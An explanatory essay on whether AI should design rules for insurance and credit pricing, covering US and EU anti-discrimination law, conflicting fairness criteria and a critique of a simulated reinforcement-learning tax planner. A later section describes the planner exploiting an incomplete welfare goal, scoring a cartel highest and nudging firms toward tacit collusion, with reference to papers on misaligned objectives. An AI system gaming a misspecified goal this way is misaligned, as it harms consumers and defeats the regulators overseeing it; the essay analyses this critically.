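# Using AI to design the rules for insurance and credit pricing: the case for, the case against, and the conditions for safe oversight

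## How insurance and credit prices are regulated, and what an AI could take over

The price of insurance or consumer credit depends on a forecast. An insurer sets a premium before it knows whether the customer will make a claim, and a lender sets an interest rate before it knows whether the borrower will repay. Most people need health, motor and home insurance, and most need to borrow at some point, so governments restrict what firms may charge for these products, what information they may use to set the price, and when they may turn a customer away.

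Firms use AI to predict costs and set prices. Regulators could use it for regulatory design, which means choosing what the rules for those prices measure, reward, forbid and tax. The dispute over AI-designed regulation concerns only the regulator's use. Researchers have trained AI systems in simulated markets to design such rules, and government agencies have begun to draft regulations with AI. Supporters want to go further because an AI can try out far more rules than a committee can. Opponents fear that this would legitimise opaque pricing by giving official standing to prices that neither the customer nor an outside reviewer can explain. Others would keep to short, simple rules written by people. Part of the disagreement is about what price regulation should achieve, since its aims conflict even in a town of 200 households.

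### Two districts and one insurer

Suppose 100 households live on a hill and 100 in a valley that floods. Each hill household costs its home insurer $400 a year in expected claims, and each valley household costs $800. This example ignores the insurer's expenses and profit. The households differ in how much they are willing or able to pay.

| District | Households | Expected claims, each | Most they will pay |
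|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 60 | $400 | $500 |
| Hill | 40 | $400 | $650 |
| Valley | 50 | $800 | $700 |
| Valley | 50 | $800 | $1,000 |

If the insurer charges everyone the same price, it starts at $600 a year, the average cost. Sixty hill households find that too much and leave. The remaining 140 customers cost the insurer $96,000 a year and pay it $84,000, so it raises the price to $686 to break even. The other 40 hill households then leave too. Only the valley households remain, and covering them costs $800 each. Half of them can't afford that, so only 50 of the town's 200 households end up insured.

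Economists call this adverse selection. At a uniform price, the customers who stay tend to be the ones who cost the insurer the most. The process can stop partway. If the last 40 hill households had been willing to pay $700, the price would have settled at $686. A legal requirement to buy insurance, which is common for motor insurance, also stops it.

Risk-based pricing, which charges each customer according to the predicted cost of serving them, avoids the problem. Every household on the hill buys cover at $400, and half the households in the valley buy it at $800. That leaves 150 households with cover instead of 50, which is a serious argument for pricing by risk. But the 50 households without cover are all in the valley, and they go without because they cannot afford another $100.

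Lending works in much the same way. Suppose 2% of one group of borrowers and 10% of another will repay nothing. A lender must charge the first group about 2% interest and the second about 11% to get its money back after a year, before covering its own costs.

### What regulators do now

In the United States, states are the main regulators of insurance. They rely mainly on rate filings, in which insurers submit their prices and the justification for them to a state regulator. The regulator's staff check whether the claims data support the prices. Some states require insurers to wait for approval before using new prices, while others let them use the prices during the review. The filed-rate doctrine also bars certain challenges to filed or approved rates in US courts.

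Regulators also forbid the use of certain variables, usually race, religion and national origin, and some states forbid proxies for them too. According to Xin and Huang's survey of the law and of pricing models, *Anti-discrimination Insurance Pricing*, at least four states prohibit or severely restrict the use of a driver's education and occupation in motor pricing. In the EU, the Court of Justice put solidarity, the sharing of risk across groups, above accuracy when it struck down a clause that had let insurers charge men and women differently where accurate statistics supported it. Since 21 December 2012, insurers there have had to ignore sex when they set premiums.

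Other rules limit prices directly. US health insurers may charge an older adult at most three times what they charge a younger one, and many jurisdictions cap interest rates.

In credit, American lenders must also give applicants the reasons for a refusal. This duty comes from Regulation B, the rule through which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applies the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The regulation covers every stage of a loan from application to collection, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. In the EU, a new consumer credit directive has applied since 20 November 2026, the start date reported by Regulation Tomorrow (2023). According to the European Parliament's summary, consumers can now demand human intervention if a machine has assessed their creditworthiness, and lenders may not use data from social networks in the assessment. Mondaq's *An Overview of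 the New Consumer Credit Directive* also lists interest-rate caps among the changes.

### Three meanings of discrimination

Insurers often use "discrimination" neutrally, to mean the routine sorting of customers by risk. Unfair discrimination, in the narrower actuarial sense, is a difference in price that does not match the difference in expected cost. By that standard, if the valley's expected cost is twice the hill's, charging the valley twice as much is fair and charging both $600 is suspect.

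Anti-discrimination law looks at how pricing treats groups. Suppose most valley households belong to an ethnic minority. An insurer that charged them more because of their ethnicity would be discriminating directly, which American lawyers call disparate treatment. If the insurer priced by postcode instead, the minority would still pay more, even though the insurer never looked at ethnicity. The postcode would then be a proxy, a permitted variable that carries information about a forbidden one. Disparate impact is the disproportionate harm that such a neutral-looking rule does to a protected group, whatever its intent. The nearest European concept is indirect discrimination. Under both, a firm can defend its rule by showing a legitimate reason for it, such as flood risk.

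Banning variables one by one worked acceptably when people chose the variables. Rick Swedloff, a law professor at Rutgers, argued on the blog ProMarket that this approach fails once an insurer's AI analyzes millions of data points. The software can find a combination of harmless-looking facts that tracks race, even though nobody supplied race or an obvious proxy for it. New York had just told life insurers to prove that their algorithms did not rely on prohibited categories and to explain why some customers paid more. Swedloff thought both demands were misguided, the second because no causal explanation can cover so many variables at once.

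US federal credit law has changed the most. Regulation B had included an "effects test", its name for disparate impact, since 1977. In April 2026, the CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), deleted the test and added a sentence saying that the Act does not provide for one. The Bureau bases its argument on the Act's wording. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under statutes that refer to the consequences of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which uses the phrase "otherwise make unavailable". The Equal Credit Opportunity Act only forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other listed traits, which the Bureau reads as making no reference to effects.

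Opponents cited a Senate committee's 1976 statement that courts and agencies were free to "look at the effects of a creditor's practices". They also pointed to the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans, which has no wording about effects either, but under which the Supreme Court allowed claims based on effects in 2015. The Bureau answers that the credit act, unlike the statutes in the Court's earlier cases, has no such wording even in nearby provisions. That reading is reasonable but hardly conclusive, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the credit act itself.

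Under the new rule, a lender that uses a neutral criterion breaks the law only if it designs or applies that criterion as a proxy, intending to favour or harm a protected group. That intention will be hard to prove where a model found the proxy and no employee knew of it.

The amended regulation took effect on 21 July 2026 and remains in force in December. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs had sued in Washington in May, but they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case. Written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, and the Bureau may well win there. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending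 Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the consumer law centre that helps to represent the two groups.

Other American law still recognises disparate impact. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision on the Fair Housing Act stands. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to withdraw its own regulations on the subject and leave the matter to the courts, and in August 

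HUD (2026) still described that step as a proposal. So a mortgage applicant can still bring a disparate-impact claim under federal law, but a federal regulation rules out such a claim when the same person applies for a car loan. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general declared in September that they would keep enforcing civil-rights protections, including in lending. Insurance prices depend mostly on state law. Colorado went furthest in 2021, when it required insurers that use external data to test whether their models discriminate unfairly.

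EU law has been steadier. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. It defines indirect discrimination as an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" that puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, a definition the Court of Justice of the EU quoted in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015). Such a practice is allowed if the firm can justify it objectively. A parallel directive covers sex. Both apply to insurance, and both set a minimum that most member states exceed. Yet when Xin and Huang surveyed the field, they knew of no jurisdiction, in the EU or elsewhere, with a legal framework for assessing indirect discrimination in insurance.

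### Fairness criteria that cannot all hold

To produce a number, a test needs a definition of a fair price. Three definitions matter most here. Equal price for equal risk means that prices depend only on expected cost. Equal average price means that each group pays the same on average. Under demand fairness, prices must lead every group to buy, or opt out, at the same rate. In the town, with an insurer that aims to break even, these definitions lead to different prices.

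| Criterion | Hill price | Valley price | Hill opt-out rate | Valley opt-out rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal price for equal risk | $400 | $800 | 0% | 50% |
| Equal average price | $600 | $600 | 60%, then rising | 0% at first |
| Demand fairness | $500 | $700 | 0% | 0% |

The top two rows conflict whenever costs differ, because prices cannot both follow cost and be equal. The conflicts with demand fairness are partly about money. A single price of $500 would keep everyone in the market if taxpayers covered the insurer's loss of $20,000 a year. With risk-based prices, a $100 voucher for each of the 50 poorer valley households would also keep everyone in the market, at a total cost of $5,000. A regulator with no budget must raise the money through premiums, and at prices of $500 and $700, the hill households pay it.

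Those prices would not survive open competition, because a rival could offer coverage on the hill for $450 and win every customer there. Keeping them in place requires a rule or a transfer between insurers, such as risk adjustment, a public formula that moves money to insurers with sicker members. Demand fairness also has a flaw, which is that charging everybody $1,001 satisfies it completely, since nobody in either district buys.

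Computer scientists have produced dozens of further criteria, and Huang and Xin, in *Designing Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, identify the ones that suit premiums. "Fairness through unawareness" leaves the protected trait out of the model. It is common in the industry but does nothing about proxies. Demographic parity, which is stricter than equal average price, requires premiums to be independent of the trait. Conditional demographic parity allows only differences that come from legitimate risk factors. To apply it in the town, someone would first have to decide whether living in the valley is a legitimate factor.

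Huang and Xin also tested fairer pricing models on French motor insurance data, with gender as the protected trait. Predictions became modestly less accurate, and in some scenarios the fairer model attracted more low-risk drivers. That is encouraging, but accuracy would probably fall further if two groups' costs differed as much as the hill's and the valley's.

### Four degrees of delegation

A regulator that wants an AI's help with all this can hand over more or less of the work.

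1. AI checks filings. It reads each rate filing and flags, say, a postcode surcharge that the claims data do not support. Officials decide what to do about it. This is enforcement of existing rules, and no rule changes.
2. AI drafts a rule that people adopt. Officials choose the aim, the AI proposes the text, and the agency or legislature amends it, passes it or throws it out.
3. AI chooses the numbers in a rule whose form people fixed. Officials decide that there will be a price band, a cap or a tax, and the AI works out how high or how steep.
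4. AI changes the rule continuously, without approval of each change. Officials approve an objective and perhaps some outer limits, and the system moves the numbers as the market moves.

Some people already worry about regulators using AI to draft rules. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal to drop the effects test, and some commenters asked whether AI had written the proposal. The Bureau replied that this "did not occur" and that its own staff had done the drafting and research.

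In the town, the choice of numbers in a pricing rule affects who has insurance. Suppose officials have ruled that every insurer must serve both districts and that the valley price may exceed the hill price by no more than a fixed sum. If that sum is $200, the insurer breaks even at $500 on the hill and $700 in the valley, and every household has cover. If it is $100, the prices start at $550 and $650, and 60 hill households leave. If it is $300, the prices are $450 and $750, and the poorer half of the valley drops out. The numbers also matter in a fairness tax, which taxes a firm's profit at a rate that falls as the firm serves different groups more equally. How much unequal access costs the firm depends on the rates chosen.

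Adjusting the permitted gap continuously is attractive because the right number changes over time. The CFPB's rule took eight months from proposal to effect, while a flood can alter expected claims overnight. But if a system adjusted the gap every month, the public would have no chance to comment on individual adjustments. Some adjustments would also determine who keeps their insurance. If expected claims in the valley rose to $900, no pair of prices would both cover the insurer's costs and keep all 200 households in the market. The system would then have to choose which households lose cover, using the weights officials gave it at the start.

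## A regulator trained in simulation: the tax on unequal access

The officials in the town chose the permitted price gap themselves. In *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets*, Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) gave a similar choice to an AI. They built MarketSim, a simulated market where firms sell health insurance or credit to customers with different incomes, and trained an AI to set a fairness tax on those firms. The AI acts as what economists call a social planner, which sets rules to maximise a stated measure of welfare. The researchers fixed the form of the tax in advance, so the AI chose only the rates.

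They report that the AI's tax made access up to 16% more equal and raised welfare in both markets. They also warn that careless use of such systems "risks legitimising opaque pricing schemes and deepening existing disparities". The warning deserves as much attention as the result, because a cartel scores highest on their measure of welfare.

### Customers, firms and prices

Each simulated market has 1,000 consumers, with incomes distributed according to the Pew Research Center's figures for Americans. Two insurers compete in the insurance market and five lenders in the credit market. The costs below are for the first insurer and the first lender.

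| Income group | Consumers | Insurance: price sensitivity | Insurance: cost to serve | Credit: price sensitivity | Credit: cost to serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 0.25 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 0.40 |
| Middle | 520 | 0.70 | 3.00 | 2.70 | 1.20 |
| Low | 280 | 0.825 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 2.05 |

The researchers assume that poorer customers cost more to serve in both markets, because they make more medical claims and default more often. Richer people are less sensitive to the price of health insurance than poorer people are, and tend to keep it even when it is expensive. They are more sensitive to the price of a loan, because they can pay cash or borrow against a house instead.

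A consumer scores each firm's offer as α − βp, where α is the product's quality, p is its price and β is the consumer's sensitivity to price. The logit rule, a standard tool in the economics of choice, turns these scores into probabilities. The chance of picking an option is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the options, including opting out. Consumers are more likely to pick a better offer but never certain to, so the model allows for hasty or mistaken choices.

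Suppose a single insurer offers cover worth 4 points before the price, opting out is worth 0, and everyone faces a price of 4. After accounting for the price, the cover is worth 3 points to a high-income consumer and 0.7 to a low-income one. About 95% of the high-income group and 67% of the low-income group buy it, a gap of 28 percentage points even though the price is the same for everyone.

In MarketSim, however, each firm sets a separate price for each income group. The software adjusts the prices until no firm can raise its profit by changing its prices alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. Under the logit rule, a firm's most profitable mark-up over cost is 1/(β(1 − s)), where s is its share of the group. An insurer with 45% of each group would therefore charge high-income consumers about 9.8 and low-income consumers about 5.7, although the high-income group costs it less.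 Prices in the simulated insurance market depend more on what each group is willing to pay than on risk. Credit prices are closer to true risk-based pricing. The first lender, with 17% of each group, would charge low-income borrowers about 2.6 and high-income borrowers 1, the lowest price the model allows.

Access is equal when both income groups opt out at the same rate. If every firm charges a given group the same price, this happens when β times p is the same for both groups. High-income consumers would then pay 3.3 times the low-income price for insurance. For credit they would pay three quarters of the low-income price, though they cost the first lender only a fifth as much to serve. Both ratios are about twice what the firms would choose, so a firm can close its access gap only by cutting the low-income price, raising the high-income price, or both.

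The two simulated markets, which the researchers call empirically calibrated, match real data only loosely. With no tax, 13.7% of the simulated consumers go without health insurance, compared with 7.9% of the American working population in the census figure they cite.

### How the tax works

A firm's gap is the largest difference between any two income groups in the share of consumers who buy from it. If 40% of high-income consumers and 28% of low-income consumers buy from one insurer, its gap is 0.12 and its fairness score is 0.88. The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 1 into 20 brackets of 0.05 and gave each bracket its own profit tax rate.

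The researchers started from a linear schedule, in which the tax rate falls by 5 percentage points per bracket, from 95% at the bottom to zero at the top. A firm that scores 0.88 is in the bracket from 0.85 to 0.90 and pays 10%. If it cuts its gap to 0.09, it scores 0.91 and pays 5%. It then keeps 95% of its profit instead of 90%, so it will give up as much as about 5.3% of its pre-tax profit (1 − 0.90/0.95) to reach the lower rate.

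Within a bracket, the tax gives a firm no reason to narrow its gap. The prices that maximise a firm's profit also maximise 90% of that profit, so a firm with a gap of 0.14 gains nothing by reducing it to 0.11. The firm with a gap of 0.12 would in practice stop at 0.10, where the lower rate begins. The incentive is also much stronger for the least fair firms. A firm would give up as much as 9.1% of its pre-tax profit to move from a rate of 50% to 45%, and as much as half to move from 95% to 90%.

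### How the planner found its rates

The planner used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. Here an action is a complete schedule of 20 rates. The simulated firms respond with new prices, the consumers choose, and the resulting welfare determines the reward. The researchers used an algorithm called soft actor-critic, which trains one neural network to propose actions and another to predict their rewards. A bonus for trying varied schedules keeps the search from settling on one too early. Training took 2 million steps, and the researchers repeated it from five random starting points.

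The researchers gave future rewards no weight, so the planner sought the schedule with the best immediate result. The simulation included no firms that entered or left the market, or that learned over several years to exploit differences between the brackets. The researchers suggest studying taxation over many periods in later work.

A free search over 20 rates could easily return a jagged schedule in which a fairer firm pays more than a less fair one. To discourage that, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward, equal to the sum of the absolute differences between the learned and linear rates, multiplied by 100 in insurance and by 10 in credit. Moving one rate 5 percentage points away from its linear value therefore lowers the reward by 5 units in insurance and by half a unit in credit. If no firm falls in a bracket, its rate stays close to the linear one, because changing it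 would add to the penalty without any offsetting gain. The researchers call the resulting schedule transparent and easy to interpret, though whether that is enough is a separate question.

### From one firm's gap to the market's

The tax applies to each firm's own gap, but the planner's goal concerns the whole market. Market fairness is 1 minus the largest difference between any two groups' opt-out rates. Thibodeau and colleagues give a short proof connecting the firms' gaps to this market-wide measure.

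An income group's opt-out rate is 1 minus the sum of the shares of that group that buy from each firm. The difference between any two groups' opt-out rates is therefore the sum of the differences between their shares at the individual firms, because the 1s cancel. If there are n firms and each has a gap of at most e, the market's opt-out gap is at most n times e.

The researchers also trained a planner to maximise fairness alone, and its results can be used to check how informative the bound is for a regulator. Both insurers scored 0.947, a gap of 0.053 each. The bound is therefore 0.106, very close to the actual market gap of 0.105. The five lenders scored between 0.763 and 0.902, so the largest gap was 0.237. Five times 0.237 is more than 1, and two opt-out rates can never differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative for credit.

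The actual gap in the credit market was 0.209, smaller than the worst lender's gap on its own. This can only happen if the lenders lean towards different groups and partly offset each other. An appendix gives a bound that grows more slowly with the number of firms, but it treats the firms' gaps as independent and ignores any average lean towards one group, even though a regulator's worry is that firms may all lean the same way.

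These details affect who pays the tax. If one insurer in the town covers only the hill, another covers only the valley, and every household has cover, the market's opt-out gap is zero. But each insurer has a gap of 1, so under the linear schedule each pays 95% of its profit in tax. A lender that specialised in poor borrowers would face the same problem.

Small firms have the opposite advantage. An insurer that sells to 4% of high-income consumers and no one else has a gap of only 0.04, so it scores 0.96 and pays no tax. Twenty-five such insurers could cover every high-income consumer and no low-income consumer without paying any tax. A large insurer might get the same treatment by splitting into subsidiaries. This looks fixable, for instance by dividing each firm's gap by its total market share.

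### What the tax achieved

The researchers compared the learned tax with the linear one, an untaxed free market, and a cartel in which the firms set prices jointly to maximise their total profit. They express after-tax profit as a fraction of the cartel's.

| Market and regime | Profit | Fairness | Opt-out rate | Welfare (profit × fairness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance, free market | 0.697 | 0.821 | 13.7% | 0.572 |
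| Insurance, linear tax | 0.642 | 0.895 | 12.0% | 0.575 |
| Insurance, learned tax | 0.707 | 0.895 | 12.1% | 0.633 |
| Insurance, cartel | 1.000 | 0.851 | 33.5% | 0.851 |
| Credit, free market | 0.630 | 0.660 | 17.3% | 0.416 |
| Credit, linear tax | 0.551 | 0.712 | 15.9% | 0.392 |
| Credit, learned tax | 0.622 | 0.767 | 21.8% | 0.477 |
| Credit, cartel | 1.000 | 0.709 | 39.5% | 0.709 |

In insurance, both taxes improved on the free market in fairness and in the number of people with cover, but the learned tax did no better than the linear one on either measure. It couldn't have done much better on fairness, because its score of 0.895 matched the highest that the fairness-maximising planner achieved. The learned tax's 10% advantage in welfare was entirely profit for the insurers. According to an appendix, the two taxes led to similar prices, and the planner that set the learned tax raised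 welfare by lowering the rates in the brackets the insurers had already reached.

The case for the AI is stronger in credit. The learned tax raised fairness from 0.660 to 0.767, compared with 0.712 under the linear tax and 0.791 under the fairness-maximising planner. It also left lenders with almost as much profit as they had without a tax. However, the opt-out rate rose from 17.3% to 21.8%, so 45 more people in every 1,000 had no loan. The linear tax left 14 fewer people in every 1,000 without one.

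In both credit and insurance, low-income consumers opted out less under the learned tax than in the free market. The increase in opt-outs came from the high- and middle-income groups. A rich household that pays cash instead of borrowing has arguably lost little, and the researchers' assumptions about credit support that. This argument is harder to make for the middle-income group, which makes up more than half of the simulated population.

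### Where the tax money goes

The welfare measure counts profit after tax, and the model leaves the revenue unspent, so every dollar of tax counts as a loss. The planner can raise measured welfare by cutting the rate in whichever bracket firms end up in, as long as the cut does not lead firms to move into a worse one. A finance ministry would see the same cut as a transfer from the public to the insurers. If the measure counted public revenue, the learned tax would lose at least part of its advantage in insurance.

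Unlike the 2025 version, an earlier model by the same five researchers returned the tax revenue to consumers as a subsidy. In *Fairness Incentives in Response to Unfair Dynamic Pricing*, Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues (2024) trained a planner to set tax rates in five brackets and divide the revenue between two groups of consumers. The planner learned to give about 66% of it to the group that bought less. The model had four firms, but each had its own customers, so they did not compete with one another as firms do in the 2025 version.

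The 2024 study compared three planners. One chose a policy and kept it, another looked at the firms' profits and fairness before choosing, and the third could change the policy at every step. The third did best, averaging 2.06 for profit times fairness, compared with 1.21 when there was no policy. The researchers also report a 13.19% gain over firms that voluntarily maximise profit times fairness. That figure is probably too high, because they score one of these firms at 0.97 in one table and 0.77 in another. Its profit and fairness multiply to 0.97, and using that score would reduce the gain to about 10%. The standard error on the third planner's average was 0.15, so it clearly beat having no policy but may not have beaten the voluntary firms.

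One of the four firms ended up with a lower score than it had without any policy, 1.15 instead of 1.49. The researchers attribute this partly to the firm's fairer price being higher than its most profitable one. The gap between its two groups of customers narrowed as the price rose, because fewer people in either group could afford to buy.

Two practical problems from 2024 also apply to the later model. First, to work out each firm's gap, a tax authority would need data on the firm's individual customers as well as on the wider market. Second, although every training run produced the same pattern of lower taxes for fairer firms, the rates varied from run to run, so a firm might reasonably ask why it owes the rate from one run and not another. In the master's thesis of the same title, Thibodeau (2024) also warns more broadly that once AI governs a market, the AI's bad effects become particularly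 hard to escape.

### Why a cartel scores best

Cartels are illegal in most places because they raise prices and sell less. Yet in both simulated markets, the cartel had by far the highest welfare. It was also fairer than the free market, although it left a third of consumers without health insurance and almost 40% without credit. Thibodeau and colleagues acknowledge that a cartel "simply makes all consumers more equally unlikely to participate."

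An example with small numbers shows the fault more clearly. Suppose the town's insurer has no rival and can charge each district whatever it likes. Consumer surplus, in the last column, is the most that customers would have paid minus what they paid.

| Hill price | Valley price | Households without cover | Profit | Fairness | Profit × fairness | Profit + consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
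| $500 | $700 | 0 | $0 | 1.0 | $0 | $21,000 |
| $500 | $1,000 | 50 | $20,000 | 0.5 | $10,000 | $26,000 |
| $650 | $1,000 | 110 | $20,000 | 0.9 | $18,000 | $20,000 |

The score, profit times fairness, is highest when the hill price is $650 and the valley price is $1,000, which leaves 110 of the 200 households without cover. Raising the hill price from $500 to $650 adds nothing to profit, but it drives away 60 hill households. This brings the hill's opt-out rate close to the valley's and raises the score by 80%. The prices that cover everybody score zero because the insurer only breaks even.

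The measure adapts one of the welfare measures in *The AI Economist*, in which Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a planner to set income taxes in a simulated economy. The original multiplied equality by the productivity of the simulated workers, who also got the tax revenue back in equal shares. Thibodeau and colleagues kept the multiplication but replaced productivity with firms' profit, so consumers affect the score only through what they spend and through the differences between their opt-out rates.

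The learned tax moved the insurers part of the way toward acting as a cartel. They earned slightly more after tax (0.707) than they had with no tax (0.697), so their pre-tax profits must have risen. The researchers call this "policy-induced tacit cooperation", meaning that firms compete less hard without agreeing to. They regard it as a benefit because, in their account, competition had been reducing the firms' joint profits, and the planner fixed this while making the market friendlier to consumers.

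The cause is probably the tax itself. An insurer that undercuts its rival to win high-income customers widens its own gap and risks a higher tax rate, so both insurers have a reason to keep prices high for those customers. In insurance, these customers pay the largest mark-ups. Some of the extra profit may therefore come from people who kept their cover and paid more for it. The researchers report no measure of consumer surplus, so their claim that the tax aligns firms' and consumers' interests remains unproven.

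Regulation has helped lenders to coordinate before. Knittel and Stango (2003), in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, studied American states' limits on credit-card interest rates in the 1980s. Some limits were higher than the rates that competition would have produced, so they should have had no effect. But early in the decade, lenders often tacitly colluded by charging the limit. This became harder to sustain as the market turned national. A fairness tax differs from a ceiling because it changes what firms gain from competing. But its thresholds would also be public, so every firm could aim for them, and the researchers want further work on whether such a tax is compatible with antitrust law.

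### The problem of an incomplete goal

The flaw is an example of a general problem. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analysed a machine that improves the world according to a list of goods that omits some of the things people value. Resources are limited, so more of one good means less of another. They proved that if the machine settles on a final state, everything missing from the list will be at its lowest possible level. If a missing good were above that level, the machine could trade a little of it for more of a listed good, so it would not yet have finished. They compare this to King Midas, who wished for gold and forgot that he needed to eat.

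The planner's list does not include consumer surplus. The theorem does not apply exactly, because firms can't profit without customers, and under the logit rule customers always keep some surplus. The planner can also tax a firm's gap but cannot order the firm to charge more, and the penalty keeps the planner's tax rates near the linear schedule.

That penalty may have had a benefit beyond its stated purpose, because penalizing a planner for straying from a familiar schedule also limits how far it can exploit a faulty goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI system pursuing a fixed goal defined purely by outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, and that limiting its capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still yields something valuable. The paper is concerned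 with superintelligent machines, which are very far from a tax on two insurers. In credit, the penalty was ten times weaker and opt-outs rose, but the two markets differ in so many other ways that this is only a hint that the penalty helped.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose either letting the goal refer to everything that matters or letting people revise it as they see the results. MarketSim suits the second approach well, since a user can replace the welfare measure and run the market again. The choice of replacement matters because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out about the AI Economist, the ranking of tax schedules depends on the welfare function.

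Thibodeau and colleagues suggest measuring fairness by consumer surplus instead of demand. For each group, they would add up e raised to the score of each firm's offer, take the logarithm, and divide by the group's price sensitivity to convert the result into money. They would then require the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups to be small. This is still a test of equality, and it can fail in the same way. In the worst row of the table, where prices are $650 and $1,000, nobody in the town has any consumer surplus, so the two districts would count as perfectly equal.

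It also conflicts with equal access. Under the logit rule, two groups with the same opt-out rate have the same logarithm, so their surpluses differ only because the logarithm is divided by each group's price sensitivity. With the insurance figures, the high-income group would have 3.3 times the surplus of the low-income group. In *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*, the source of the demand-fairness criterion, Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022) found the same kind of conflict in other models of demand.

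Their more basic objection to demand fairness is that, with one seller and linear demand, any move towards equal demand reduces both profit and consumer surplus, and so total welfare. This is partly because the seller raises the price for the group that was buying more. Fairness in surplus also lowers total welfare.

This counts against both criteria, but less than it first appears. In one of the paper's illustrations, 35% of the population value the product at anything up to 1 and the rest at up to 4.5, and each unit costs 0.6 to supply. On those numbers, equal demand raises the share of the lower-valuing group that buys from 20% to 41% and reduces the other group's share from 43% to 41%. More people buy overall, yet consumer surplus falls by 3%, because surplus is a sum of money and so gives more weight to people who can pay more. The same problem arises in the town example. Profit plus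 consumer surplus puts the cartel-like prices last, as it should, but it ranks $500 and $1,000 above the prices that cover everybody, because the 50 poorer valley households would pay at most $700 for cover that costs $800.

A criterion based on the worst-served group avoids the cartel problem. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan, 2026) calls it Rawlsian demand fairness, after the philosopher John Rawls, and contrasts it with parity. It measures the share of people who buy in the group with the lowest demand, so making other groups worse off can never improve the score. In the three rows of the town's table, that share is 100%, 50% and 40%. The learned credit tax would probably do well by this standard, since low-income borrowers opted out less than in the free market. The 45 extra people in every 1,000 without a loan would not count against it, because they came from the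 groups that had been better served.

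## The case for letting AI design pricing rules

People wrote the interest-rate ceilings that helped American lenders collude in the 1980s. Legislators can choose a bad objective as easily as the designers of a simulation can, but only the designers can rerun the same period with a better one. Supporters of AI in government therefore insist on comparing AI with human decision-making. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, the legal scholars Coglianese and Lai (2022) ask "what will work better: human algorithms or digital ones". By human algorithms they mean both the workings of the brain and the procedures of legislatures, courts and agencies.

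*Artificially Intelligent Regulation* (Cuéllar and Huq, 2022) uses its title phrase for both algorithms that define a legal norm and algorithms that guide how officials carry it out. Only the first kind designs rules, but much of the case for AI in regulation is based on the success of the second.

### More filings than staff

Regulators rarely have enough staff for their work. *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (Coglianese and Lai, The Regulatory Review, 2022) gives the example of the US tax agency. In early 2022, the agency estimated that as many as 35 million returns were still waiting to be processed, and it planned to hire up to 10,000 people to sort through the paperwork.

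Insurance departments have the same problem on a smaller scale. Insurers in Texas submitted more than 26,000 property and casualty policy forms in 2019, according to Insurance Journal. In 2020 the state's insurance department added $20.50 to the cost of each filing to pay for software that speeds up the review. The software compares each new form with every form the department has approved since April 2014 and checks that the key information is complete. The department also planned to use machine learning to find clauses that reviewers should question or object to. Policy forms set out coverage rather than prices, but similar software could flag an unusual surcharge in a rate filing.

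The firms that submit these filings use AI too. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) summarises surveys of larger insurers by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. In 2021, 88% of motor insurers were using AI, planning to use it or exploring it, and 40% were doing so to set rates. In 2025, 63% of health insurers were doing so for pricing and plan design. Officials cannot easily check such models by hand.

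All this supports using AI to check filings more than using it to design rules, because a department probably spends far more time applying a pricing rule than writing one. Even the checking can stall when the software has to pass cases to people. *Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) describes a US tax programme that successfully used software to predict who had under-reported their income. The agency halted the programme in 2014 because the system for passing flagged cases to human examiners did not meet its technical requirements.

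### Consistent judgement

Coglianese and Lai also argue that people are unreliable judges because they can keep only a handful of variables in mind at once, get tired, and favour evidence for what they already believe. Sunstein and Gaffe write in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) that algorithms generally forecast more accurately than people and make better decisions when the goal is specified.

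The gains can be large. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) cites research on pretrial detention in New York, where an algorithm distinguished high-risk from low-risk defendants better than judges did. If the courts had detained the riskiest defendants first, they could in principle have jailed 42% fewer people with no increase in crime.

Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call this kind of reasoning the "Awful Human Argument" and consider it far too optimistic for decisions about people. The argument also applies poorly to rule design. Judges decide thousands of similar cases, and the courts can later see which released defendants reoffended, but a regulator might set a price cap only once in several years and have no such record to learn from.

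A pricing rule in force can treat like cases alike whether a person or an AI wrote it. Officials chose the town's $200 limit on the price gap, for example, and it is consistent. An AI may even be the less consistent designer, since the 2024 fairness-tax planner produced different rates in different training runs.

### An objective in writing

Whoever trains a planner must specify what it should maximise. Kleinberg and colleagues think this makes automated decisions easier to question than human ones. People may lie about why they made a choice, and often they don't know why, because they construct their reasons afterwards. An investigator can look up an algorithm's objective and training data, then change one input and run the algorithm again.

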